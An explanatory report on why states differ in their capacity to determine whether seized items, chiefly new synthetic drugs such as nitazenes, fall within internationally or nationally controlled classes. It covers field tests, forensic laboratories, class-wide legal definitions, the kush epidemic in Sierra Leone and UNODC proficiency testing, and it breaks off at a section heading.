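# Unequal national capacity to decide whether an item is controlled

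## What it takes to decide whether an item belongs to a controlled class

Governments restrict many dangerous goods by international agreement, including narcotic drugs, the ingredients of chemical weapons and some kinds of advanced technology. Proposals to restrict the most capable AI models follow a similar pattern. Such an agreement usually lists what it covers and leaves each member state to find out whether the powder or drum its officers are inspecting is on the list. An official finding that a specific item does or does not fall within a controlled class is called a determination. States differ enormously in the laboratories, trained staff and money they have for making determinations, so the same rule can be enforced strictly at one port and barely at a neighboring one.

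### Named items and described classes

An agreement can use item listing, which controls only individually named items, or class listing, which controls every item that fits a general description. Chemical weapons controls use both. The Australia Group, an informal arrangement among exporting countries, names the precursors (ingredients) on its list one by one. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans the weapons themselves, lists both single chemicals and whole families. A family entry covers a wide array of related chemicals, including chemicals that nobody has made yet (Costanzi, 2023).

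The case for controlling classes is strongest where chemists can invent items faster than officials can name them. In 2024, 45 countries reported 101 psychoactive substances that the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) had never recorded before, according to its *101 newly emerged NPS reported in 2024* (2025). Many new substances differ from a banned drug by one slight change to the molecule, and where the law lists individual items, each is legal until someone adds its name. Germany responded in 2016 with a law that describes synthetic cannabinoids, laboratory-made imitations of the active substance in cannabis, as combinations of a head, a linker, a core and a tail. The law controls any molecule that combines the listed parts. Producers still adapted, and *Identification of the synthetic cannabinoid‐type new psychoactive substance, CH‐PIACA, in seized material* links the law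 to the appearance of molecules with unusual tails.

Listing a class of items instead of naming each one leaves more of the work to states. When a treaty body names an item, a national laboratory only has to check for a match. When it describes a class, each state must repeatedly apply the description to items the drafters never saw. Suppose a definition covers "core C with a side chain of one to six carbon atoms". To enforce a ban on one named member of this family, a chemist needs a pure sample of that substance and a method of comparison. To enforce a ban on the whole family, the chemist must work out the structure of an unfamiliar molecule, find the core and count the carbons in the side chain. Someone must then interpret the definition as a lawyer would, deciding, for example, whether it covers a branched chain or a chain with a fluorine atom on the end.

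A broad class can be easier to enforce than a list of near-identical names, because the laboratory need not choose between the structures that fit the evidence if they all lie inside the class. Identification is harder at the edges, where some of those structures may fall outside it. Some classes are also very wide. *History of Organophosphorus Compounds in the Context of Their Use* (2025) describes one entry in the Convention's second schedule as practically unlimited, so no officer could carry a complete list of what it covers.

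### From selection to report

A determination begins when an officer picks an item out. Ports and post offices handle far more than anyone can open, so officers choose what to inspect using X-ray scanners, dogs, shipping documents and hunches. The equipment costs little compared with a laboratory's. It is harder to get information about which shipments deserve suspicion and enough staff to open them. Selection also affects what officials later believe about the traffic. The New York City Department of Investigation's *Field Testing for Fentanyl* (2024), a watchdog's study of drug tests in the city's jails, reports that in 2022 jail investigators field-tested 707 items from the mail, 140 from visiting areas and 9 from front entrances. The jail authority told the city council that most fentanyl came in by post, a conclusion that is hard to separate from where its officers had been looking.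 When a weak state selects poorly, its statistics don't show the failure, because they leave out whatever was in the containers nobody opened.

The next step is the presumptive test, a field test that suggests what an item may be but does not prove it. For drugs, this usually means dropping a little of the material into a pouch of reagent and watching for a colour. The test takes minutes and is quick to learn. In New York, certification on one brand of kit required an officer to assist with 20 tests, while training alone was enough for the brand that replaced it. The officer guesses the drug by eye and then chooses the kit for that drug, so a wrong guess can produce a false negative (missing something that is there). False positives (reporting something that is not there) arise because the reagents react with groups of atoms that many harmless products also contain. New York State's inspector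 general found that ibuprofen could set off a test for fentanyl or heroin, and that tea from the prison shop could set off one for cannabis.

Some police forces have lacked even these kits. In UNODC's *60 Years of Laboratory Science in International Drug Control* (2014), the agency's head, Yury Fedotov, complained that police in too many parts of the world could neither detect drugs nor analyse suspicious substances. More commonly, in rich places too, officials are tempted to treat the colour change as a determination. New York's courts will not convict on a field test, yet the city's jails punished detainees based on one. Under Colorado's *House Bill 26-1020*, which became law in March 2026, a judge must warn anyone pleading to drug possession after such a test that the tests give false positives and are inadmissible. The judge must also say that the defendant can request analysis by an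 accredited laboratory, a right that is useful only where such a laboratory exists.

Confirmatory analysis is laboratory work that identifies an item firmly enough for a legal decision. The standard instrument joins a chromatograph to a mass spectrometer. The chromatograph separates the substances in a sample by sending them through a long column, where they travel at different speeds. The spectrometer then breaks up each substance and weighs the fragments, which form a pattern characteristic of the molecule. A laboratory needs trained chemists to interpret the patterns, steady electricity, pure gases and someone to repair the machine. Results can take days or weeks, according to a 2026 report on field testing carried by the Texas broadcaster KVIA. Even the New York investigators, who had a large city's resources, sent only a sample of the disputed items to a laboratory to save time and money.

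Donors like to give instruments, which are the most visible part of this step. The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe warns in *Forensic services and infrastructure* that equipment does not by itself reflect the quality of a laboratory's work, and advises assessors to look at maintenance and at how staff keep up their expertise. The International Forensic Strategic Alliance's *Minimum Requirements for Identification of Seized Drugs*, a baseline from six regional networks of forensic laboratories, has equipment as one of five headings, alongside staff competence, the handling and interpretation of evidence, validated procedures, and quality management. UNODC's *Staff skill requirements and equipment recommendations for forensic science laboratories* also lists skills and training with equipment. A state that buys a spectrometer but neglects the rest ends up with a backlog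 or a machine that doesn't work.

To be sure of an identification, the chemist compares the unknown with a reference standard, a certified pure sample. The laboratory runs both under the same conditions and checks that they leave the chromatography column at the same time and break into the same fragments. Class listing causes the most difficulty at this step, because a class contains substances for which nobody sells a standard. *Soft Independent Modeling of Class Analogies* (2025) lists the lack of standards as one of the obstacles to identifying new drugs, along with the speed at which they outpace existing methods. Chemical weapons inspectors face the same difficulty, because the Convention has no complete list of relevant chemicals for them to stock. *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals in the Unambiguous Identification* (2026) uses a test exercise in that field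 to argue for authentic samples. A strong laboratory can synthesise the missing standard or work out the structure with more expensive instruments, but a weak one reports "not identified", and the goods are usually released.

Once the chemist has identified the substance, somebody has to apply the legal definition. This takes little equipment, but it requires someone who understands both chemistry and law, and few customs posts employ such a person. An officer who searches the control list for the name on the label will miss a chemical listed under a different name, and will miss every unnamed member of a listed family. Costanzi built prototype software to help export officers handle lists that contain families. His later tool, CMF-CW, turns a chemical's name into a molecular structure and checks it against listed chemicals and families, according to American University. Such a tool could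 spare a poor state much of the cost of this step, but it needs a name or other identifier, so it cannot help with an unlabelled powder or a false label. It also cannot settle which definition applies. UNODC notes that the legal status of new drugs can differ widely from country to country, so two laboratories that agree on a molecule may correctly reach opposite determinations.

The last step is to write a report that a court or another state will accept. It has to document who held the sample at each moment, which methods the laboratory used and how sure the analyst is. A weak state can do all the chemistry correctly and still have its report rejected because a defence lawyer finds a gap in the custody record or a foreign customs service has no reason to trust the signature.

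### Accreditation and proficiency testing

A foreign court cannot inspect the laboratory behind every report, so it looks for accreditation, which is formal recognition by an outside body that a laboratory works to a standard. This is usually ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories. Many organisations hold certificates under ISO 9001, a general standard for quality management, but UNODC warns in its guidance for drug laboratories that ISO 9001 is no substitute because it does not address technical competence. Accreditation can also make it easier for states to agree to accept one another's test results or determinations, which is known as mutual recognition.

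A proficiency test checks a laboratory's work directly. An organiser sends the same unknown samples to many laboratories and grades the results they report. UNODC, which has run such exercises for drug laboratories since the 1990s, considers participation essential to a quality system and ultimately to accreditation. The tests can catch errors that a review of paperwork would miss, but they somewhat overstate routine performance, since staff generally know when a sample is a test and can give it to their best analyst. Neither accreditation nor proficiency testing covers how customs officers select items for analysis, so a laboratory can pass both while receiving almost nothing from them.

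### How the gaps multiply

A state's chance of detecting a controlled consignment is the share of consignments it tests multiplied by the share of controlled items its laboratories recognise when they test them. The figures below are invented and based on the assumption that officers choose consignments at random.

| Case (invented figures) | Consignments tested | Controlled items recognised | Chance of detection |
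|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 20% | 95% | 19% |
| State B | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| State B with A's laboratory | 5% | 95% | 4.75% |
| State B with A's rate of testing | 20% | 40% | 8% |

State A is more than nine times as likely as State B to catch a given consignment. Giving B a laboratory as good as A's, the usual form of assistance, would raise its detection rate only to 4.75%. Opening more consignments would help B more, even with its poor laboratory, because A's coverage is four times B's while its recognition rate is less than two and a half times B's. Better intelligence would also help. If B's officers still opened 5% of consignments but selected them well enough to include 15% of the controlled ones, B's detection rate would reach 6%.

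A smuggler who ships regularly has good reason to route everything through State B. Over ten consignments, the chance of losing at least one is about 88% in State A and 18% in State B.

When controlled items are rare, most of the alarms from a test that sounds accurate can be false. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state tests 1,000 items, of which 10 are controlled, and recognises 95% of those. That gives 9.5 correct alarms on average. If the test also reacts to 5% of the 990 lawful items, it adds 49.5 false alarms, and about 84% of all alarms are wrong. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, there would be only about one false alarm, or 9% of the total.

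Published error figures often leave out what they are a percentage of. KVIA reports that manufacturers estimate an error rate of about 4% for field tests. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Quattrone Center, whose work Penn Current summarised, estimate that the tests wrongly implicate around 30,000 people a year, compared with some 773,000 US drug arrests that involve the tests. That is also about 4%, so their estimate may be based on the manufacturers' figure. The researchers called the true rate unknown.

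The New York figures are far worse. Officers tested 848 mail items for fentanyl and 753 came up positive, but a laboratory confirmed only about 15% of the 71 positives that the Department of Investigation sent it. The resulting "85% false positive" figure is the share of positives that were wrong, so it is not directly comparable with the 5% and 0.1% above. The comparable rate can be roughly estimated. If the sample was representative, about 640 positives were false and at most about 735 of the 848 items were clean, so the kits reacted to at least 87% of clean items. The test therefore barely distinguished contaminated mail from clean mail among items that officers had already picked out as suspicious. The same brand of kit was wrong in 38% of cases on prisoners' mail in Massachusetts, so an error rate from one setting is a poor guide to another.

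Laboratories work to a stricter rule. American guidelines for seized drugs require an analytical scheme to "preclude a false positive identification and minimize false negatives". This is an earlier wording, reproduced by NIST, the US standards institute. Putting the stricter requirement on false positives protects defendants. It also lets a poor laboratory look respectable, because a laboratory that identifies very little will make few false accusations, and nobody complains about the shipments it misses.

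The two kinds of test work well together. In the invented case with the 5% false positive rate, a laboratory has to examine only the 59 or so items, out of 1,000, that the field kit flags to identify the false positives. A state that has the field kit but no laboratory must either hold about fifty lawful consignments to stop nine or ten controlled ones, or let all the flagged consignments through.

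## Class-wide controls on fentanyls and nitazenes

Governments have taken class listing furthest with synthetic opioids, laboratory-made drugs that act on the body much as morphine does. Fentanyl, a hospital painkiller, has many illicit relatives. The nitazenes are a separate family, some stronger than fentanyl, and have spread through street markets since 2019. Because producers keep altering both kinds of molecule, several governments no longer rely only on lists of named drugs, but the United Nations still adds these drugs to its treaties one at a time.

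### The treaty lists

International drug control rests mainly on the Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 and the Convention on Psychotropic Substances of 1971. A World Health Organization expert committee reviews a substance and recommends control, and then the Commission on Narcotic Drugs, which has 53 member states, votes. At its session of 9–13 March 2026, the Commission added two nitazenes, N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene and N-desethyl etonitazene, to the 1961 treaty and a synthetic cannabinoid, MDMB-FUBINACA, to the 1971 treaty. The Secretary-General notified governments on 29 May. UNODC's *CND decisions on international control of two nitazenes enters into force* (2026) gives that day as the effective date for the nitazenes and 25 November 2026 for the cannabinoid, since the 1971 treaty allows states 180 days to adjust.

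Laboratories first reported the cannabinoid to UNODC in 2015, N-desethyl etonitazene in 2021 and N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene in 2023, so control came three to eleven years after the first report. A new psychoactive substance (roughly, a drug of abuse that the treaties did not cover when it appeared) lasts on average less than two years on a national market (UNODC, 2026). The comparison is a little unfair to the Commission, because the review is meant to pick out drugs that persist and do harm, and the cannabinoid had turned up in 26 countries by 2026. Still, the lists are falling behind. UNODC (2026) had counted 1,444 new psychoactive substances at the time of the March session and 1,525 by 6 August, an increase of 81 in five months, compared with three additions to the treaties.

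### National classes in China, the United States and Britain

China has controlled all fentanyl-related substances since 2019, all synthetic cannabinoids since 2021 and all nitazenes since 1 July 2025. Wang (2025), in *China to regulate all nitazene-related substances*, quotes an official who, in explaining the nitazene control, pointed to substitutes for drugs that China had regulated only a year before. China also still lists substances by name. Its July 2025 catalogue contains 396 named substances as well as the three classes, according to LexisNexis' *Three Authorities Issue New Catalogs on Narcotic Drugs and Psychotropic Substances*. ChemRadar, a chemical compliance site, gives a later total of 412.

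The United States began controlling fentanyl-related substances as a class in February 2018 under a temporary order, and U.S. Congress' *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (2025) made the control permanent. The statute is dated 16 July 2025, but the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) gives the signing date as 17 July. The Act covers any substance that differs from fentanyl by one or more of five kinds of structural change, unless the government has exempted it or listed it elsewhere. The Attorney General may publish a list of substances that fit, but a substance missing from that list is still controlled, so prosecutors can bring cases over substances the government has not named.

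Britain first controlled nitazenes by name. The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), the government's expert adviser, recommended action in July 2022, and ministers listed 14 nitazenes in March 2024. A class definition followed on 15 January 2025, to stop criminals from escaping control by making minor changes to the drugs. It put the whole family in Class A, where supply carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, according to the Home Office's *The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2024* (2025). The academics and the chemical and pharmaceutical industries that ministers consulted knew of no legitimate uses apart from possible research, according to the Home Office's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) (No. 2)* (2024).

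In outline, the British definition in *The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 (Amendment) (No. 2) Order 2024* (2024) starts from a chemical skeleton that nitazenes share and sets out seven kinds of change to it. A compound belongs to the class if changes of those kinds turn the skeleton into that compound and its molecular mass is no more than 500 units. The text limits the size of many of the groups that may be attached and, for one part of the molecule, specifies the positions at which an attachment counts.

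Such a definition needs frequent revision. In December 2023 the ACMD rewrote its draft, partly to align it with other countries' approaches, after a nitazene that the draft did not cover turned up in Britain. It revised the draft again in April 2024. That November, two months before the definition took effect, it proposed a wider version (ACMD, 2024), and in October 2025 it advised widening the definition again.

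### What a laboratory has to do with an unfamiliar molecule

A state laboratory may receive a tablet containing a nitazene that nobody has reported before. Software compares the drug's fragment pattern with a library of known drugs, which does not include it. The nearest matches are likely to be other nitazenes, so an experienced chemist may be able to tell that the molecule probably belongs to the family. A less experienced chemist may report the nearest match as the drug's identity, or report nothing.

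Finding out how the atoms are arranged is harder. Isomers are molecules made of the same atoms joined up differently. They weigh the same and can break into nearly the same pieces, yet a definition that specifies positions may make one isomer a Class A drug and leave another outside the class. Chemists normally need a reference standard of each isomer to tell them apart. UNODC supplies some laboratories with standards, but only those that have already been made.

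Without a reference standard, laboratories usually turn to nuclear magnetic resonance, which shows how a molecule's atoms are connected. A full-sized instrument costs several hundred thousand dollars or more, runs on liquid helium and needs a specialist to interpret the results. It also needs a larger sample than a mass spectrometer does, and the sample must be reasonably pure. A tablet containing a trace of a very potent opioid among fillers may be too impure and contain too little of the drug. A well-funded laboratory can purify the drug and use a university's instrument, while a laboratory with one ageing spectrometer can report only a "possible nitazene".

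The choice of method matters as much as the equipment. A targeted method is very sensitive but detects only the drugs on a preset list, while a full scan records whatever falls within a range of masses. UNODC's *Emerging global developments* (2026) recommends broad screening for this reason, and asks laboratories to share partial identifications early when they suspect a potent opioid. A report of "some kind of nitazene" is enough for a hospital, and probably for a customs officer deciding what to hold. Whether it is enough for a conviction depends on how the legislature worded the class.

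Cheap presumptive tests do not solve the problem, because manufacturers design nitazene test strips around one or two members of the family. UNODC's *Increasing nitazene and orphine analogues (synthetic opioids)* (2026), written with the forensic scientist Victoria Marland, warns that a negative result does not rule out the others. By then governments had reported 34 nitazenes to UNODC. Caffeine, a common additive in heroin, also triggers false positives on some strips. Neither nitazene strips nor fentanyl strips detect the orphines, a newer opioid family. A state that adopts a class definition and buys strips to enforce it is therefore most likely to miss the new drugs the class was meant to add.

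### Who reports new drugs

UNODC collects reports of new substances in a database called the Early Warning Advisory. According to UNODC (2025), laboratories found 688 different new psychoactive substances in drug samples in 2024, including 101 that were new to its records. The provisional figures for 2025/6 are 698 substances, including 110 new ones, and only 33 countries reported the new ones. Even fewer countries submitted toxicology cases, in which a laboratory tests for the drug in the body of someone who has died or fallen ill, for example. All of the cases for 2024 came from 20 laboratories in 13 countries in the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania, and none came from Africa.

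A table in UNODC's *Top ten globally most widespread newly emerged NPS in drug samples* (2025) shows the continents where each of ten new substances had been found. Africa is missing from all ten rows, although the accompanying text describes the leading substance as present on every continent. Some African reporting exists. Over the years, 155 countries and territories have reported something, and by August 2026 laboratories in Europe and Africa had reported one newly recorded cannabinoid. UNODC cautions that its examples of new drug forms reflect differences in analytical capacity, surveillance and reporting practice.

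When a country reports no cases of a drug, the drug may not have arrived. It is also possible that nobody tested for it, that a laboratory tested but could not identify it, or that a laboratory identified it but nobody reported the result. The significance of a lack of reports depends on how likely the country is to detect and report the drug. As a hypothetical example, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a certain nitazene is circulating in a country. If the country's laboratories would detect and report it 90% of the time, a lack of reports should lower the estimate to about 9%. If they would do so 5% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 49%. An official who found the lack of reports equally reassuring in both cases would badly underestimate the chance that the drug is circulating in the second.

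The bias also affects which drugs the treaties control, because UNODC gives its data to the World Health Organization and member states to help them choose. Africa is not listed among the continents where laboratories had identified any of the three substances added in 2026. Those three may well have been the right choices, but a drug that does most of its damage where no laboratory can identify it has little chance of being considered for control.

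### Kush in Sierra Leone

The best documented case of late identification is kush, a cheap smoked drug that reached Sierra Leone around 2017 and was the country's most widely used drug by 2020. It was rumoured to contain fentanyl, tramadol, formaldehyde or human bones. The authorities organised group cremations in 2022 to cope with the deaths, and the president declared a national emergency over drug use in April 2024. *Kush in Sierra Leone* (Bird Ruiz Benitez de Lugo and de Bruijne, 2025) notes that no results from conclusive testing had been made public by then.

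The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC) and the Dutch institute Clingendael tested 39 samples in Freetown over a week in late May and early June 2024, at the request of Sierra Leone's drug enforcement agency. They used an infrared spectrometer, which identifies substances by the light they absorb. GI-TOC's *FTIR spectrometer testing of the substance sold as 'Kush'* (2024) gave the first indication of nitazenes and synthetic cannabinoids. The government then sent 17 samples to a laboratory in Spain for confirmation. The laboratory found nitazenes in 53% of them and the cannabinoid MDMB-4en-PINACA in 47%, but no fentanyl or tramadol. Even this laboratory listed one finding only as an "isomer" of the cannabinoid.

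Samples that officials had kept from earlier seizures show that a consignment seized at the airport in 2019 contained the cannabinoid, five years before the public learned of it. Nitazenes probably arrived later, perhaps in late 2022, when deaths rose. International partners had also tested some police samples, so a few officials may have known more than the public did. In Mauritius, official laboratory data showed a nitazene in April 2024, and forensic experts put the usual lag at about six months. ABC News' *Highly potent opioids are showing up in drug users in Africa* reported in June 2024, two months after the Mauritian result, that the Freetown and Bissau tests were the first to find nitazenes among drug users in Africa.

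The delay mattered for treatment, because naloxone reverses opioid overdoses but synthetic cannabinoids have no known antidote. Users could not tell which they had bought, since the street labels "hard" and "mild" had little to do with the contents. Since early 2023, a senior medical examiner in Freetown had been performing three or four autopsies a week on bodies with signs consistent with kush use. The signs were also consistent with opioid overdose, but nobody could confirm the cause without detailed toxicology, so deaths like these do not appear in UNODC's toxicology figures.

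Better chemical testing would have solved only part of this problem. Bird Ruiz Benitez de Lugo and de Bruijne also describe bribery, selective arrests and politicians who delayed action until after the 2023 election. Sierra Leone's police have since opened a new forensic laboratory, in July 2026 (Premier Media, *IGP Commissions Modern TOCU Forensic Laboratory*, 2026), and acquired two more instruments that November (Parker, *SLP Acquires Advanced Equipment to Strengthen Forensic Drug Detection*, 2026).

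In Guinea-Bissau, the team tested nine samples in the field but could not confirm the results because it had difficulty exporting the samples. International transfers of controlled drugs generally need permits from both the exporting and importing countries, so a country without a confirmatory laboratory may struggle to use one abroad.

### When two states define the same family differently

ACMD (2026) compared Germany's definition of the orphines with the one it was proposing for Britain. Germany uses a single definition built around two structural diagrams. The ACMD thought a single definition in words alone would be long and confusing, so it proposed two. The German text omits a group of related drugs that the British proposal includes, one of which a Welsh drug-testing service had already found in the UK. The German text also covers some variations that the British proposal does not.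 The same drug could therefore be controlled as an orphine in one country but fall outside the class in the other.

For this reason, a state can more safely accept another state's identification of a molecule than its finding on whether the molecule is controlled. States can reliably recognize each other's findings on control only where their definitions match, and keeping the definitions matched takes continual effort, as Britain's revisions to its nitazene draft show.

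Britain also has a much broader control, the Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, which defines drugs by their effect on the mind and so probably covers a new opioid from the day it appears, whatever its structure. The Act's penalties are lighter, with a maximum of seven years for supply, and it does not ban simple possession outside prisons.

### Whether class listing helps weak states

One argument is that class listing widens the gap between states. Suppose ten nitazenes circulate and a treaty names four. State A's laboratory can identify all ten, while State B's can identify only three, all among the four named. If both states follow the treaty list, A can act against four drugs and B against three. If both adopt a class definition, A can act against ten and B still against three. Sellers of the seven drugs that B cannot identify then have a strong reason to prefer B's market.

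Class-wide control would still save B a great deal of legislative work. If B lists drugs individually, it must amend its law whenever a new one appears, and weak states often do this late or not at all. Sierra Leone's main drug law dates from 2008. Bird Ruiz Benitez de Lugo and de Bruijne recommend that countries with limited resources list whole families of drugs, because exact structures can be expensive to identify. Their example wording covers "synthetic cannabinoids, its chemical diversities, its analogues" and adds a non-exhaustive list of examples. Under such a law, B's chemists need to show only that a drug belongs to the family. If they could do that for eight of the ten nitazenes, B would be able to act against eight instead of three.

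Much of the disagreement comes from treating these two kinds of class as one. The British definition is precise, but applying it to borderline substances can require determining the molecule's full structure, the most demanding task for a laboratory. The looser wording is easy to apply, but a defence lawyer can ask what counts as an analogue, and B may have nobody qualified to answer. Loose wording can also cover useful medicines, as the ACMD warned in the case of the orphines, some of whose chemical relatives are antipsychotic drugs.

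B could copy a precise definition from a richer state. It would then have to notice when the text became outdated, and Britain's expert council has proposed changes to its nitazene wording four times in two years. Keeping the definition current is still less work than adding each new nitazene by name. A weak state seems better off with a class-wide control than without one, provided that its courts accept proof that a substance belongs to the chemical family. If they don't, the control adds little to what the state can enforce.

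Weak states might gain more from class controls in the countries where the drugs are made. *China's tightened drug control measures bring major results* (Wang, 2025) quotes an official of China's Ministry of Public Security, who said that since the fentanyl class control China had received no reports from other countries of seizing such substances of Chinese origin. The official has an interest in making this claim, and a seizure leads to such a report only if the receiving country can identify the drug and trace it. China's ban on cannabinoids as a class, however, evidently did not cut off the supply. In interviews for the kush study in 2024, three years after the ban, people in the Freetown trade said that they bought active ingredients from Chinese suppliers by courier, though their accounts do not show how much came that way.

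## United Nations support for drug-testing laboratories

UNODC provides the best-known help for laboratories that cannot identify new drugs. Its Laboratory and Scientific Section in Vienna gives national laboratories reference standards, field test kits, written methods and training, and runs a free proficiency test, the International Collaborative Exercises.

### Standards, kits and manuals

Reference standards are probably the most useful of these, because firm identification depends so much on them. In 2013 UNODC sent 2,267 samples of reference standards to laboratories in 51 countries. Laboratories that take part in the exercises receive standards every two years, and other national drug laboratories can ask for them. The range consists mainly of drugs already under international control, with a few newer ones such as the stimulant mephedrone. Chemists will usually have to get standards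 for drugs that appeared in the past year from another source.

The field kits are presumptive tests for police and customs officers. Some detect drugs, others detect precursors, and a pocket version detects acetic anhydride, the chemical that traffickers use to turn morphine into heroin. UNODC also publishes manuals with recommended testing methods for whole families of drugs, including synthetic cannabinoids and cathinones, a family of stimulants that includes mephedrone. A manual costs almost nothing to share, but most of the methods for new drugs require a working mass spectrometer.

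### One exercise, from registration to result

UNODC holds two rounds of the exercises a year. A laboratory signs up for seized materials, urine samples or both. It then needs an import certificate, because the vials contain controlled drugs, some of them from police seizures. It has to apply for the certificate to the national authority that licenses trade in narcotics, often a health ministry office with no connection to forensic work.

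UNODC's *Guidelines for importing test and reference samples* covers only the import step, which UNODC also asked participants to rate separately from the rest of the exercise in its survey. A country with a slow or barely functioning licensing office can miss a round before its chemists have seen a sample. Such a country probably also has a weak laboratory, so the paperwork tends to exclude the countries with the most to learn.

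In the second round of international proficiency testing in 2025, the Philippine Drug Enforcement Agency's laboratory received four vials from Vienna on 29 October. Its chemists analysed them by several methods, including gas chromatography with mass spectrometry, and submitted their results on 29 January 2026. By early February the agency had announced that they found all eight components (The Manila Times, *PDEA laboratory passes intl forensic proficiency testing*, 2026). The perfect score shows what the staff can do with time and care, but they had three months for four vials, far longer than a court or a customs post could usually wait.

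UNODC grades the answers and sends each laboratory a confidential report on its own results. A panel of outside forensic experts reviews the results as a whole. UNODC then publishes a summary that identifies laboratories only by a random code.

### What 94 laboratories found in the same urine

UNODC's *Laboratory and forensic science services* lists summary reports for rounds up to the first of 2025. UNODC's *International Collaborative Exercises (ICE) Summary Report* (2018) covers the urine samples from the second round of 2017. It is useful because it shows every laboratory's answer beside the methods that laboratory used. The figures are nine years old, and many of these laboratories will have new staff and equipment.

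For this round, UNODC added known amounts of drugs to urine, divided it into portions and freeze-dried them. One sample contained none of the drugs on the exercise's list of possible substances. Norketamine, which appears in the table, is a substance the body makes from ketamine. The table counts each wrongly reported substance as a false positive, so one laboratory can account for several.

| What the sample contained | Laboratories that got it right | False positives | False negatives |
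|---|---|---|---|
| Mephedrone | 60% | 8 | 16 |
| Morphine | 88% | 10 | 5 |
| No listed drug | 96% | 5 | none possible |
| Ketamine | 89% | 3 in the whole sample | 4 |
| Norketamine | 88% | see ketamine | 4 |

Governments had added mephedrone to the 1971 treaty in 2015, and UNODC had included it in its exercises and reference standards for several years. Of the 94 laboratories, 56 identified it and 16 tested for it but missed it. UNODC's summary gives the number that did not test for it as 19 but lists 22 codes, and 22 brings the total to 94. Of the 72 laboratories that tested for mephedrone, 78% identified it.

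Thirteen of the 16 laboratories that tested for mephedrone and missed it used gas chromatography with mass spectrometry, the standard confirmatory technique, so old equipment does not explain most of the misses. Some of their methods may not have been sensitive enough, since two laboratories that did find mephedrone reported that it was at the limit of what they could detect. Others may not have prepared the urine in a way that made the drug detectable, or may have had no mephedrone data to compare with. In any of these cases, a validated method (one that the laboratory has shown to work on its own equipment) and a reference standard might help, but another spectrometer would not.

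The laboratories that did not test for mephedrone are more worrying in one respect, because their reports did not always make this clear. One wrote that the sample contained no controlled drugs and was negative in both screening and confirmatory tests. A judge who received that report would have no way of knowing that the laboratory had never tested for mephedrone. Others wrote that they had found no "common" or "targeted" drugs. UNODC recorded all of these as analyses not performed, which is fair for grading.

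Some of the false positives would have mattered in court. Two laboratories reported methamphetamine in the mephedrone sample, one of them instead of mephedrone. The two molecules are similar and produce the same main fragment in a mass spectrometer, so a hurried analyst can confuse them. Running a reference standard of each drug alongside the sample would normally distinguish them. Another laboratory reported buprenorphine, an opioid medicine that has little in common with mephedrone.

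The drug-free sample gave the best result, 96%, but a laboratory that tests for very few drugs passes it as easily as a good one.

UNODC also asks laboratories to measure how much of a drug is present, which matters where the law sets penalties by quantity. Only 43 did so. UNODC grades each measurement with a z-score:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) ÷ accepted spread of results

A score between −2 and 2 is satisfactory, a score below −3 or above 3 is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is questionable. If the accepted value were 860 nanograms per millilitre and the accepted spread 100, a laboratory reporting 1,100 would score 2.4, which is questionable. For morphine, 81% of the laboratories that measured it scored satisfactorily and 14% unsatisfactorily.

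### Who takes part

According to UNODC's *International Collaborative Exercises (ICE) Programme*, more than 400 laboratories from over 110 countries have taken part. This cumulative total includes laboratories that joined once and never returned, so it is larger than the number in any one round. In the second round of 2017, 241 laboratories from 74 countries took part. Of these, 200 analysed seized materials and 95 analysed urine, with some doing both.

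The United Nations has 193 member states, so roughly 80 have probably never sent in a result. More than 60% of member states were absent from the 2017 round. Some absent countries are small and rely on a neighbour's laboratory. Others have no laboratory that could take part, or have one that did not apply. The laboratories in the table volunteered, obtained their import certificates and finished the work on time. Drug laboratories worldwide therefore probably performed worse on average than those in the table, and UNODC warns against treating the results as an overview of the profession.

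### Asking the recipients

UNODC has published surveys on the impact of its assistance for each year from 2012 to 2019 and for 2022. It ran the survey for 2013 in May and June 2014, and 157 institutions in more than 48 countries responded. Of those that rated UNODC's exercises, 95% called their impact on the laboratory's work good or very good. Ninety per cent of respondents used UNODC's manuals.

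The approval figures are weak evidence of impact. The respondents receive free services and want them to continue, and a laboratory that found the services useless had little reason to respond. UNODC did not report how many institutions it had asked. It also did not compare recipients with similar laboratories that received nothing, so even a real improvement could have had another cause.

The answers about field kits are based on even fewer responses. UNODC reported that 72% of respondents who had received kits rated them good or very good, and that 58% used them regularly or often. Every percentage in the breakdown is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that about seven institutions answered. If so, the 14% who said they never used the kits were one institution.

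Recipients can better judge what they lack, although they also have a reason to ask for more. The table gives the share of respondents who reported each difficulty.

| Difficulty | With drugs already under control | With new psychoactive substances |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining reference standards | 61% | 73% |
| Validated methods | 44% | 32% |
| Instruments and techniques | 19% | 25% |
| Staff experience in identifying new drugs | not listed | 40% |
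| Reporting, including gaps in national law | not listed | 39% |

Reference standards were by far the most common problem, and many fewer laboratories complained about instruments. Respondents mentioned the cost of standards, trouble finding a supplier and difficult regulatory procedures. Some could not work out which standard they needed to identify an unknown drug. These answers could be useful to donors who prefer to give instruments, although they are more than ten years old and come only from laboratories that already had enough equipment to be listed with UNODC.

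In the survey, 19% of respondents included drugs already under international control when listing the new psychoactive substances they had analysed. These laboratories may have identified the molecules correctly, but they were wrong, or at least out of date, about whether a treaty covered the drugs. Better instruments would not fix this problem, and an analyst who makes the same mistake on a real case will give police the wrong determination.

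Repeated results from the same laboratories would measure impact better than a survey, and UNODC has them. Eleven laboratories made unsatisfactory measurements in the first round of 2017. Nine of them measured drugs again in the second round, and seven of these reached a satisfactory score for at least one substance, though four of the group also had an unsatisfactory one. Some of this improvement may be luck, because a laboratory that has just had its worst result will tend to do better next time by chance alone. Five laboratories triggered a warning in three consecutive rounds, which is harder to attribute to chance. A convincing study would compare the scores over time of laboratories that received standards or training with those of similar laboratories that did not.

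### Private marks and no authority

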